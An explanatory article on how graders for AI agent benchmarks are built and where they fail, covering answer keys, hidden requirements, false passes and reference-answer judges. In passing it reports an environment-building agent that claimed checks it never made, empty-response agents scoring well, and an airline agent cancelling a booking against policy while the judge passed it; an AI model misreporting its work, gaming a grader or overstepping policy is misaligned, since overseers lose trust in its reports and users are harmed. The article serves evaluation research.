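# Grader design for agent benchmarks: how what the judge knows and the agent does not affects the score

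## What a grader does and what it knows that the agent does not

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks, each paired with a procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions in an environment, which is the software, files, databases and tools it works with. It may run shell commands, call functions that change a database, or click and type in a desktop program. When the agent stops, a grader scores the attempt. The grader can be a script, a test suite, a model or a person.

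In older AI benchmarks, such as image-labelling tests, the grader only has to compare one label with another. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, trace the extra difficulty of agent benchmarks to two sources. The task needs a working environment, which the benchmark's developers can set up wrongly, and the result is free text, code or edited files, for which there is no single correct string.

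The example throughout is a task from a large collection of desktop tasks that AI agents built on top of real software for *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026). The task uses Aerobridge, a flight-management application. The instruction asks the agent to find the total flight time, in minutes, of all flight plans that belong to the operator SkyHigh Surveyors and took place in October 2023, and to save the number in utilization_report.txt. Two flights count, one from 10:00 to 10:45 on 5 October and the other from 14:00 to 15:30 on 12 October, so the answer is 45 + 90 = 135. The database also contains distractors, which are flights by other operators or in other months. At the start, the agent knows neither the total nor how many flights to look for. The grader has the total from the data that set up the environment, and accepts anything from 133 to 137.

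A run leaves two kinds of evidence. The trajectory is the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, said and did. The final state is the condition of the environment when the agent stops, which here mostly means the contents of the report file. The two don't always match. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight, when the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, an agent could give the right answer, "135 minutes", in its closing message but fail the task because it never saved the file.

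### Three kinds of grader

A reference-based check is a rule that compares the final state or output with a reference solution, with no model judging. The reference solution is whatever worked solution, end state or code patch the benchmark's authors treat as correct. For the flight task, a few lines of code could open the file, read the number and pass the agent if the number lies between 133 and 137. Such a check costs almost nothing to run and returns the same verdict every time, but Anthropic notes that it is brittle. A parser written for a bare number may fail on "Total: 135 minutes", and one benchmark's grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits. The tolerance in the flight task guards against rejecting such small differences, but it also passes an agent whose addition is off by a minute, since the true total is exactly 135.

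A judge is a grader that is itself a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Aggarwal and colleagues grade the flight task this way. Their judge goes through the trajectory with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that it marks met or unmet. The rubric has five: the agent located the operator's flight plans, picked out those from October 2023, viewed their times, opened or created the report file, and saved the correct total. The score is a weighted sum,

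$$V(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \cdot \mathrm{VLM}(\tau, c_i, I)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $c_i$ a criterion, $w_i$ its points and $I$ the extra information the judge holds. The VLM term is the judge's verdict on one criterion, 1 or 0. An agent that finds both flights and then adds them up wrongly therefore keeps part of the credit. A judge copes with unexpected wording and formats far better than a parser does. It also costs more, can change its mind between calls, and needs calibration against people.

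The remaining kind of grader is a person. Anthropic ranks human graders as the highest in quality but also the slowest and most expensive, so it recommends them mainly for checking the judges. A human grader doesn't automatically know the right answer either. Someone who opens the report file without knowing the total has to find the flights and calculate it, and can miss a flight just as the agent can.

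Software testers have long used the term "test oracle" for any source of information that tells them whether a program behaved correctly, and the term covers all of these. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the oracle problem as distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour.

### Facts the agent can find and requirements it cannot

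Privileged information is anything the grader has that the agent does not. In the flight task it includes the total, the times of the two flights and the warning about distractors. Giving the grader the 135-minute total is fair to the agent, which can work it out from two records in the database by doing the task properly. It also saves the grader from repeating the task, with the same chances of error. Aggarwal and colleagues say explicitly that privileged information is meant to help the judge and should not make the task artificially harder for the agent.

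If the instruction had not named the file but the grader still looked only for utilization_report.txt, an agent could find both flights, get 135, save it as october_total.txt and fail. It could not have found the expected name by searching Aerobridge. The file name would then be a hidden requirement, a condition the grader enforces but the agent can neither infer from the task nor discover in the environment. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found this kind of fault, where a task asks for a script without specifying a path but the tests require a particular one.

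The difference becomes sharper with the grader written as a function,

$$\text{score} = G(\tau, s_T, I)$$

of the trajectory $\tau$, the final state $s_T$ and the privileged information $I$. Some graders ignore one of these; the few lines of code above never look at $\tau$. Let $K(p, s_0)$ stand for everything an agent could learn from the instruction $p$ and by acting in the environment from its starting state $s_0$. The fairness condition is then

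$$\text{for every requirement } r \text{ that can change the score:} \quad K(p, s_0) \Rightarrow r.$$

The grader may use privileged information to check whether the agent met a requirement, but every requirement must follow from what the agent could learn.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, apply nearly this rule to tasks that a model writes for training other models. They accept a task only if the agent can read in the instruction, or infer from the workspace, every requirement that the private tests check. They call this contract validity, and they pair it with oracle validity, which means that the reference solution passes the tests in a fresh environment. Oracle validity alone is weak evidence that a task is fair, because whoever wrote the reference solution knew the file name.

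Their working rules also show how much an instruction may leave out. The instruction has to state any requirement that has no other public source. A requirement documented in a local README or configuration file can stay there, provided the instruction gives the agent a clear place to start looking. The instruction must name a secondary deliverable, but its detailed format can be in the documentation. A check that merely rejects placeholders, stale outputs or hard-coded answers can go unannounced, since it adds no requirement. The flight task is fair by these rules, because the operator, month and file name are in the instruction and the total is in the database. Anthropic's formula, that everything the grader checks "should be clear from the task description", is a little too strict if read literally, since the description doesn't give the total that the agent is supposed to find.

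*Relic* (2026), a paper on organisations of cooperating agents, sets the rule that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the specification calls for correct handling of JSON, for example, a JSON file the agent has never seen is a proper test. The paper audited CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add pairs of interacting features to existing software. One task asked for JSON and CSV, but its tests also required YAML. Another asked for error handling, but its tests accepted only the exact text "Editing failed". The audit rejected 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs, 111 of them for clear defects and most of the rest because the specification allowed more than one reading and the tests accepted only one. The count of clear defects is more reliable, since the auditors were scoring their own system on the same benchmark and had to judge the ambiguous cases themselves.

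Some benchmarks deliberately grade agents on requirements they expect the agent to infer. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write browser games, gives each task six public requirements and four that the agent never receives. The withheld requirements cover edge cases and interactions between game systems, and are supposed to follow from the description without adding unrelated new systems. If they do, withholding them is fair and tests whether the agent thinks a design through. Deciding whether they follow means judging how people read descriptions. Anthropic's practical test for such cases is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a run.

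A judge's prompt can also include the fairness condition as an instruction. *DUET* (2026), which develops a problem-solving agent and a grading agent together, reproduces a learned grading prompt that instructs the judge to assess the agent only on the information and capabilities available during the run, and not to fault it for omitting a hidden fact. Available information includes what the agent could have found but didn't. An agent that never scrolled down far enough to see the flight of 12 October still had access to it, so a total of 45 is a genuine failure. Distractors make the task harder without making it unfair. A record is unavailable if it is behind a login that the agent has no password for, and in effect also if finding it takes more steps than the benchmark allows.

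### What the agent does out of the grader's sight

The agent may also have done or seen something that the grader cannot see. A check that opens only the report file cannot distinguish an agent that found the two flights from one that guessed the total or came across it in a leftover set-up script. Zhu and colleagues found an example in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of its airline tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, are impossible by design, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses also left the database unchanged, and it scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o.

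Having the judge read the trajectory closes part of this gap. Aggarwal and colleagues give their judge a further list of integrity checks, and a run that fails any of them scores zero. The agent must have used the intended software, reached the required state through that software's own interface, and not exploited leftovers of the set-up. These checks are sensible, but they can conflict with the fairness condition. The text of the flight task never mentions Aerobridge. An agent that opened a terminal and queried the database directly would get 135 honestly but score zero. Unless its general instructions told it to work through the application, it would be penalized for breaking a hidden requirement.

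A judge that works from the conversation can miss things a database check would catch. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an airline agent, in τ-bench's successor, that cancels a reservation against the airline's policy. The exchange ends smoothly and the judge passes it, but a comparison of the final database with the expected one fails it. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 runs, and the judge passed all 11. The judge could see the agent's tool calls but did not have the expected outcome, and giving it the policy document did not change any of the 11 verdicts. A grader's access to information limits the errors it can catch, and it can still overlook errors that this information reveals. Im sorts graders by the information they have access to and declines to rank those with different access on a single leaderboard, which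 seems right.

### False passes and false fails

A grader makes a false pass when it passes a run that failed, and a false fail when it fails a run that succeeded. Whether the run succeeded is determined by a standard outside the grader, in practice a careful person's verdict on the task as stated. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these two errors a "miss" and a "false alarm", and concludes that an oracle is a heuristic, useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading.

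Hidden requirements tend to produce false fails, as when a run is failed for putting the correct total in a wrongly named file. Actions the grader can't see tend to produce false passes, because a grader usually gives credit when it sees nothing wrong. Both tendencies have exceptions. In one run Anthropic mentions, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure. A hidden requirement can also reward the wrong runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some of its own tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but were graded on exceeding it, so models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

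For coding tasks, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, put both errors into one line. Let $\mathcal{B}(T_0)$ be the behaviour the benchmark's tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ the behaviour the prompt requires, explicitly or by implication, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ everything the reference solution happens to do. In a well-formed task these are nested:

$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G).$$

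False passes occur when a run misses a requirement in the prompt that the tests don't check. The reference solution contains incidental choices that the prompt doesn't require, and a grader that enforces them penalises a run for differing from the reference. The left-hand inclusion assumes the fairness condition, that the tests check only what the prompt requires, but CooperBench's YAML test violates it.

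The nesting also shows why making the check stricter is not a simple fix for false passes. Suppose the reference solution for the flight task writes "135" and a line break, and the grader compares files byte for byte. The grader now rejects the agent that was a minute off, but it also rejects the agent that wrote "135 minutes", which had the right number.

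## Producing the reference solution and the checks

People who build graders have usually seen the whole environment, including the database, the script that loaded it, and often a finished solution, and they use this knowledge to decide the right answer. They have mostly taken it from a fix that a programmer had already made, a final state that an annotator specified, or facts in the environment's setup scripts.

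### Tests from a fix that already exists

In *SWE-bench* (2023), agents repair real open-source software, and the reference solutions already exist. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected merged changes that resolved a reported issue and edited the project's test files. Then they ran the tests twice on each candidate, once with only the new test files in place and once with the rest of the programmer's change added. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) records later benchmarks that extend the method to other programming languages and to issues that include images.

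The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the agent's patch and accepts it only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) separates the tests into those that fail before the fix and pass after it, and regression tests, which pass both before and after and check that the rest of the software still works. The median task has 51 regression tests, but in 60% of tasks only one test checks whether the bug is fixed.

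The two runs show that the unrepaired code fails and the human fix passes, but not that a different correct fix would pass. It might not, because the programmer wrote the tests to go with one particular fix. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents a pipeline for building such tasks automatically, warns about tests that fail before the fix only because they can't run, for instance because they call a function that the fix introduces. An agent that repairs the bug but gives its function another name gets the same error. *SWE-Factory* treats these tasks as unsuitable for benchmarks because they understate what models can do. OpenAI's later audit found tests of this kind even in a subset of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened.

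### Goal states and action lists

Customer-service tasks rarely come with a ready-made solution, so an annotator decides in advance what the database should contain at the end of the conversation. In τ-bench, the grader compares the final database with that goal state. It also checks that the agent told the customer certain things, such as the price to pay, according to *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing graders. Because this method needs a single correct outcome, the benchmark's designers worded each customer's instructions so that the company's policy allows only one, as *MUA-RL* (2025) notes. A task in which the customer would be equally happy with either of two flights doesn't fit this design.

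In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the retail and airline tasks and added technical support for mobile phones. They assembled each support task from small parts. A part contains an initialization function that breaks something, for example by switching on airplane mode, and a solution function that repairs it with a tool available to the agent or the customer. It also contains an assertion, a condition that the final state must meet, such as the phone having service. They generated 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of parts and selected 114 for the benchmark.

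Building tasks this way lets a program check each one. Let $s_0$ be the state after initialization, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ the solution calls in order, and $A(s) = 1$ if state $s$ meets every assertion. The program confirms that

$$A\big(f_n \circ \cdots \circ f_1(s_0)\big) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad A\big(f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1(s_0)\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } k < n.$$

The case $k = 0$ is an agent that does nothing. The other cases are half-finished repairs, which SWE-bench's before-and-after runs don't test.

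A τ²-bench task can also use action matching, which requires every call in the reference solution to appear in the agent's run. This enforces more incidental detail than the other checks, because an agent that restores service by another route fails. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) scores the share of expected actions that the agent completed, which reduces the penalty for taking another route but still favors the reference route. With assertions, an agent that restores the connection by any route passes, even if it also changes the customer's phone plan, unless an assertion covers the plan. A comparison of the whole database would catch that change.

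Barres and colleagues use only assertions for the phone tasks, which seems right for repairs. But where an unwanted change costs the customer money, the rigidity of a full comparison is probably worth having.

### Gym-Anything: models build the environment

People wrote or refined the answers in both these benchmarks. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted more than 10,000 tasks across 200 applications, too many to write by hand, so they used models for nearly all of the work. The resulting collection, CUA-World, includes the Aerobridge flight task.

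For each application, a creation agent (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, running as a coding agent) writes scripts that install the software, load it with data and put it into the starting state for a task. The agent has to find real data, launch the application, and save screenshots and logs as evidence that everything works. Without reminders, it often stops early, uses placeholder data or reports checks it never made. Telling it to reread the guidelines each time it stops corrects many of these omissions.

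An audit agent then checks the screenshots, logs and scripts against a quality checklist. It is prompted to distrust the creation agent, ignore comments in the code, and treat missing evidence of the starting state as the most severe fault. The creation agent makes corrections based on the audit, and the cycle repeats.

Some of the faults this caught would have invalidated the grading. A task in a psychology toolkit told the agent to respond with the arrow keys, but the experiment accepted only the shift keys, so no agent could have completed a trial. A task in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, asked how many DNS queries a file contained and gave the correct answer, "19", as its example of the answer format.

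Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether the auditor should be a different model from the creator. Across ten applications, self-audits and audits by a different model both found all the critical issues, but the different model found 2.1 more issues per environment on average, mostly of low to moderate severity. In a laboratory records system, the self-audit accepted the patient data as realistic, while the other model opened the script and found a hard-coded list beneath a comment that cited health-agency sources. Elsewhere it noticed that an instruction placed a file on the desktop while the script had put it in Documents. The 2.1 figure is based on issues the auditor raised, without human confirmation, so some may not be real faults.

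### From seed tasks to a checklist

An expensive agent works in the running application, proposing about five seed tasks and trying them out. A cheaper model, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes about 75 more from these examples without running anything. A filter removes near-duplicates. For each remaining task, the pipeline launches the environment and a vision-language model checks whether the first screen matches the description. At about 80 tasks for each of 200 applications, the total would be about 16,000, of which 12,103 remained.

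In a comparison on ten applications, 88.9% of the tasks written from seeds started in the state they described, compared with 55.2% of those written without seeds. But a task can open on the right screen and still be impossible, or have the wrong answer in its key. The model that wrote most of these tasks never solved them. When Aggarwal and colleagues later collected successful runs for training, allowing the model Kimi-K2.5 up to four attempts per task, they got roughly 2,000 from about 10,000 tasks. On the remaining 8,000 or so, Kimi-K2.5 may have failed because it wasn't capable enough or because the task was faulty.

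The grader's privileged information (PI) comes from the set-up scripts, because they load the data that determines the answer. Extracting it takes three passes. First, a model without web access reads the task's files and lists each factual claim, noting whether a script hard-codes the value or computes it. A model with web search then looks for the correct value and marks the claim verified, contradicted or unverified. The final pass writes a summary for the judge, which may include only verified claims. The reason given in the prompt is that it is "MUCH BETTER to have no PI than fake PI".

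Another model turns the instruction and the verified facts into a checklist. Its prompt specifies five to eight items worth 100 points in total, each visible in screenshots and explicitly required by the task description. The last requirement builds the fairness condition into the rubric, if the model follows it. The published formula for the weighted score treats each verdict as 1 or 0, but the judge's prompt also allows half points.

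A run passes only if it earns all 100 points and clears the separate integrity checks. Suppose the five items of the flight task were worth 15, 15, 20, 10 and 40 points, with the 40 for saving the correct total. An agent that found both flights and created the file but saved the wrong total, 125, would score 60 and fail.

### How the checklist judge compared with people

To test the design, Aggarwal and colleagues compared three graders with human verdicts on 60 randomly chosen runs by Gemini 3 Flash. The checklist judge agreed with the human verdict on 56 runs (93.3%). A direct judge, which gave a single pass or fail, agreed on 49 (81.7%). Model-written scripts that checked the final state agreed on only 26 (43.3%), mostly because they couldn't parse the data.

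The comparison between the two judges doesn't isolate the benefit of giving a judge the answer, because the checklist judge had both the privileged information and a list of separate criteria, and no judge had only one of them. The paper also describes the direct judge once as receiving the trajectory and once as seeing only the end state. Separating the effects would require running the same judge on the same evidence with both aids, with each alone, and with neither.

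The base rate of success also affects how to interpret a grader's agreement with people. Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% of the test tasks according to the checklist judge, so a random sample of 60 runs should contain about 14 successes. A grader that failed every run would then agree with people about 77% of the time, not far below the direct judge's rate.

The scripts disagreed with people on 34 runs, but failing every run would have produced only about 14 disagreements. Parsing errors that end in a "fail" therefore can't explain all 34. Either many scripts passed runs that had failed, or the comparison counted a crash as a disagreement regardless of the human verdict.

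In any case, the result is about scripts that nobody had tried out, and is weak evidence about programmatic checking in general. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a report from the data company Scale AI, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had coding models write 603 checking programs for office tasks. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks, so models can write scripts that read the files correctly.

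### When the answer key is wrong

One CUA-World task uses AstroImageJ, a program for measuring the brightness of stars in images. The agent has to find the dip in a star's light as the planet WASP-12b passes in front of it, and then estimate the planet's radius, taking the star's radius as 1.599 times the Sun's. The fraction of light that the planet blocks is the square of the ratio of the two radii, so the planet's radius is the square root of the depth times the star's radius. The key gives a depth of about 1.4%, this formula, and a radius of about 1.79 Jupiter radii. The Sun's radius is 695,700 km and Jupiter's equatorial radius is 71,492 km, a ratio of 9.73, so the formula actually gives

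$$R_p = \sqrt{0.014} \times 1.599 \times 9.73 \approx 0.1183 \times 15.56 \approx 1.84 \text{ Jupiter radii}.$$

Rounding can't explain the difference. Any depth that rounds to 1.4% gives a radius between 1.81 and 1.87, and using Jupiter's slightly smaller mean radius moves the result further from the key, to 1.88. The error may come from the web search, since a published radius for WASP-12b could be based on a different estimate of the star's size. The search would then confirm a number that is wrong for this exercise.

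How much this matters depends on the tolerance, which the key doesn't specify. With a margin of 2% around 1.79, the grader would accept 1.75 to 1.83. It would fail an agent that measured a depth of exactly 1.4% and calculated correctly, but pass one that measured 1.3% and got 1.77. A margin of 5% would accept both. A tolerance has to cover errors in the key as well as noise in the agent's measurement, but builders are likely to consider only the noise.

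In another task, the agent has to look up the interaction between two drugs in a cancer-medicine app and leave the result on display. The key includes a prediction, supported by facts about the drugs, that the screen will show a severe or red warning or mention the enzyme involved. If the app classifies the interaction differently, a judge that follows the key could fail an agent that left the right screen open. A screenshot of the actual result would be a safer reference.

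Shi and colleagues also report incorrect reference files and case-sensitivity bugs that penalised correct solutions, but they don't say how many. One defence that takes little effort is to have a program recompute every derived number in a key from the key's own inputs, though this can't detect a wrong input. The check would have caught the error in the planet's radius. It would also have confirmed the key to a clinical-trial task in which 14 patients were randomised, 3 completed and 2 discontinued, leaving 9 active.

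### Environments that can be replayed

A wrong answer key does less lasting damage if the builder can correct it and re-score past runs. *AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) makes this possible in 4,783 business environments that models generated from short scenarios. Each environment starts from a fixed, seeded state, and the same action always has the same effect. The builder can therefore rebuild the final database from the starting state and the list of actions, then grade it again.

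The environments also contain rules that the agent must follow but the software doesn't enforce, for example that an event in one service must lead to a record in another. The grader tests each rule with a hidden check on the database, and the rule may also appear in company documents that the agent must find. Deriving the check and the documented version from the same rule makes them less likely to contradict each other. Someone still has to confirm that the documents include the rule and that the agent can access it.

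Twelve validators check whether a generated environment is well formed. When Jeong and Yoon had models build environments from 30 new business briefs, GPT-5.4 put the triggering event and the required record in the same service in 10 of them, so the rule no longer tested coordination between services. An environment with this mistake can still look correct. Passing all twelve validators also doesn't guarantee that the answer to any particular task is right.

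*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated market in which agents buy and sell. For every decision, the system records who acted, what they decided, whether the market platform accepted it and what changed. A program can start from the saved initial state, reapply the accepted changes, confirm that the result matches the recorded one, and score the run again without calling a model. All 2,000 runs on the main set of tasks could be rebuilt this way.

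A model judge can give identical outputs different scores. When Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three byte-identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a successful reconstruction shows consistency with the declared rules, not that the rules are correct. A grader with the wrong planetary radius would return the same wrong verdict on every replay until someone corrected the key. Replay also can't repair a misleading instruction, because the agent might have acted differently with a better one.

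### Trying out a new grader

Before using a grader, its builder should run it to confirm that it passes the reference solution and a different correct solution, and fails an empty run.

Running the reference solution catches broken parsers and missing inputs. Shi and colleagues found that a judge gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5, because the software that extracted the memo's text had dropped its charts. Once a vision model processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98. A reference solution that only writes down the known answer, such as a script that puts 135 into the file for the flight task, tests the grader but not whether the task is possible. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting a case only if a reference policy can complete it with the information visible to the agent's role.

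An empty run would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that rewarded an agent for returning nothing. Solvable tasks can have the same flaw. Shi and colleagues report weak checks that gave over 80% to blank templates or unedited files. When the right outcome is to change nothing, the grader has to check for something the agent did. In one Agentic Commerce World task, a buyer sends a message meant to make a merchant reveal its lowest acceptable price. The correct response leaves the market unchanged, but the scorer also requires the merchant to have read its own listing and returned a safe reply, so an agent that did nothing would get no credit.

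A different correct solution takes more work to produce, because someone has to solve the task again without copying the reference. Neither SWE-bench's before-and-after runs nor τ²-bench's automatic check includes one. For SWE-bench, it could be a patch by a programmer who hasn't seen the original fix or its tests. For the flight task, it could be a file that reads "Total: 135 minutes". An independent solution to the astronomy task would probably have produced about 1.84 and led someone to check the key.

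These three runs still don't show whether the grader detects a serious mistake in otherwise good work. Shi and colleagues corrupted the most important number in the finished document for 38 of their tasks. All 38 checking programs had passed the reference, and none failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error in one item, but because item scores were averaged, the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

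Scale AI sells training data and has an interest in showing that verification is hard, and the tasks came from its own collection. But the test is simple enough for any builder to repeat. Fan and colleagues did something similar. They introduced deliberate errors covering all 80 abilities they test and required the relevant checks to fail. For the flight task, the obvious corrupted answers are 45 and 90, which an agent would get by missing one of the flights.

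### Partial credit or all or nothing

With partial credit, a program can detect an error and still barely lower the score, as the 13 programs did with the wrong number. SWE-bench avoids this by requiring every test to pass. That suits a developer who wants to know whether a patch is ready to use, but on long tasks it discards a lot of information.

Shi and colleagues criticise a task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, in which the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion, but one task can't establish that, since the stronger model may have made a mistake that ruined the checklist, and the grader's single number doesn't show whether it did.

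Aggarwal and colleagues report both kinds of score. The table gives results on CUA-World-Long, a set of 200 harder tasks with manually checked set-ups. Each run could use at most 500 steps and $5.

| Model | Average score (of 100) | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.2 | 7.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 33.9 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.5 | 6.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest average but ranks second on completed tasks. The ranking by completions is fragile, because 6.0% and 5.5% of 200 tasks are 12 and 11 tasks. The averages cover all 200 tasks, so they separate the models better when completions are this rare. They are also harder to interpret, since an average of 20 points could mean that a model got a fifth of the way through every task or that it completed a fifth of them.

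An agent can also earn a high partial score for a result the user didn't want. Fan and colleagues describe a run in which a customer set a limit of $140, required a 12-month warranty and asked for the best quality among the products that qualified. The agent bought one with a quality score of 82 for $91, although another with a score of 96 cost $108. It still received 0.714 out of 1 for respecting the limits, searching in the right order and recording both candidates. Equal weights would have given a similar score of 0.75. Overall, equal weights changed the average of each of the ten models by at most 1.8 percentage points and left their order unchanged.

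Shi and colleagues recommend combining partial credit with hard gates, which are conditions a run must meet to pass, regardless of its other scores. For example, a report fails if its main number is wrong, but the scores for individual items still show how far the agent got and provide a training signal. This works best if the grader gives both results separately. If failing a gate also erases the partial score, runs that came close to passing lose their training signal.

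CUA-World requires a perfect score to pass, which in effect makes every checklist item a gate, so the judge's mistakes on minor items can change the verdict. The judge agreed with people on 90.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent and equally common on successful runs, a flawless run with five items would get all five marks only about 62% of the time, since $0.909^5 \approx 0.62$. The real figure is probably higher, because the judge disagreed with people on only four of the 60 runs overall, but the sample has only about 14 successes, too few to confirm this. The flight task needs only one gate on the result, the saved total. An agent that found both flights and saved 125 would fail and keep its 60 points for progress, and a judge that overlooked the agent opening the file could no longer fail a run that saved 135.

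## Giving the judge the answer

A builder who has a reference solution must decide whether to show it to the judge. The grader comparison on CUA-World couldn't settle this, because the judge that agreed most with people had both the verified facts and a checklist. Other researchers have varied the judge's information more carefully, though mostly with text and images rather than agent runs. They found that a reference answer helps a lot when a task has one correct answer, but can make a judge worse when there are many correct answers.

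### Why checking is easier than solving

A judge grading the flight task only has to compare two numbers if it is given the correct total. Otherwise, it has to repeat the agent's work, which a judge weaker than the agent will often get wrong.

A simple model shows what the answer changes. Suppose a judge solves each task itself, gets it right with probability $q$, and fails any run whose answer differs from its own. It then fails a correct run whenever its own answer is wrong:

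$$P(\text{false fail}) = 1 - q.$$

Now give it an answer key that is right with probability $k$, and suppose it compares answers with the key correctly with probability $m$:

$$P(\text{false fail}) \approx 1 - km.$$

Without the answer key, a judge that can solve 40% of the tasks would fail 60% of correct runs. With the key, and with $k = 0.98$ and $m = 0.97$, it would fail about 5%. Its error rate then depends on the quality of the key rather than on its ability to solve the task. This model somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a real judge can notice a bad step without solving the whole problem.

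*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that judges graded maths and reasoning poorly, and proposed that the judge first answer the question independently and then use its answer as a reference when grading. This can't help with problems the judge can't solve. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that used this method got better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but did worse than before when it was wrong, because they penalised correct work for differing from it.

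### Taking the answer from outside the judge

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave judges help that the judges could not have produced themselves. They called this help "privileged information", a term from Vladimir Vapnik's work on machine learning, where it means extra material for a learner, such as the reasoning behind a solution. In their experiments, a judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt, with or without privileged information in the judge's own prompt.

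On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with known human preferences, the judges received grading guidelines as the extra material. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 82.1% to 88.0% for the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, making Flash about as accurate as Pro without the guidelines. Both gained most in the Chat Hard category, where Flash rose from 63.5% to 77.2%.

Vibe-Eval has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by an expert. On this benchmark, Zhou and colleagues gave the judge each kind of help separately and measured the correlation between its ratings and the average human rating.

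| Extra information | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The full set raised Pro's correlation by 0.36, and the reference answer alone accounts for 0.30 of that.

The best evidence that a weaker model can grade a stronger one comes from Olympiad mathematics. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with their judgments rose by 0.37, to 0.71, when it had the worked solution. The lightweight models Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the worked solution than any judge did without it. A program that checked only the final answers reached a correlation of 0.60. It had to call a tie whenever both answers were wrong,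 while a judge with the worked solution could tell which attempt got further.

These judges all date from 2024. A current model can solve many of the same problems unaided, so it would probably gain less from being given the answer. The argument still applies to tasks that today's judges can't solve.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share of the judge's errors that each bias would explain. When the judge had the reference answer, the share for a preference for longer responses fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share for a preference for formatted text fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share for self-preference, the tendency to favour the judge's own responses, went from 43.3% to 45.5%. The number of self-preferring errors may still have fallen, because the total number of errors also changed. The percentages fit totals as small as 30 errors without the answer and 11 with it. With those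 totals, errors consistent with self-preference would have fallen from 13 to 5, and a single error would move the later figures by nine points. The safer conclusion is that a reference answer doesn't specifically correct self-preference, so a builder should still avoid using a model to judge its own runs.

### How the tests could flatter the judge

Some of the RewardBench guidelines came from the test data. For each of ten subsets in the Chat and Safety categories, Zhou and colleagues showed 20 rated responses to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked it to write general guidelines. They then used the guidelines to grade responses to every prompt in that subset, apparently including the prompts behind the original 20. They inspected the guidelines and judged them generic, but the example they print for one Chat subset covers only one kind of request, inventing a language of alphanumeric words.

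The category scores put a limit on how much this could matter. The overall score is the average of four categories, and Pro gained 4.3 points in Chat, 7.2 in Safety, 9.1 in Chat Hard and 4.8 in Reasoning. The distilled guidelines therefore contributed at most

$$\frac{4.3 + 7.2}{4} \approx 2.9$$

of the 6.3 points. The rest came from a guideline that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand for the other two categories, with their adversarial prompts in mind. This may have taught the judge how RewardBench's labels work more than how to recognise a good response. A benchmark builder is entitled to do the same thing for a fixed set of tasks, but the gain may not carry over to new ones. Distilling the guidelines from one part of the data and testing them on the rest would show how much does.

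On Vibe-Eval, the human raters also had the reference answers. If a reference was wrong, it could mislead the judge and the raters in the same way, and the result would count as agreement. The claim that the judges outperformed individual human graders is also weakened because each judge's rating combined eight calls, which removes noise that a single person's rating still contains.

### Which judges gain

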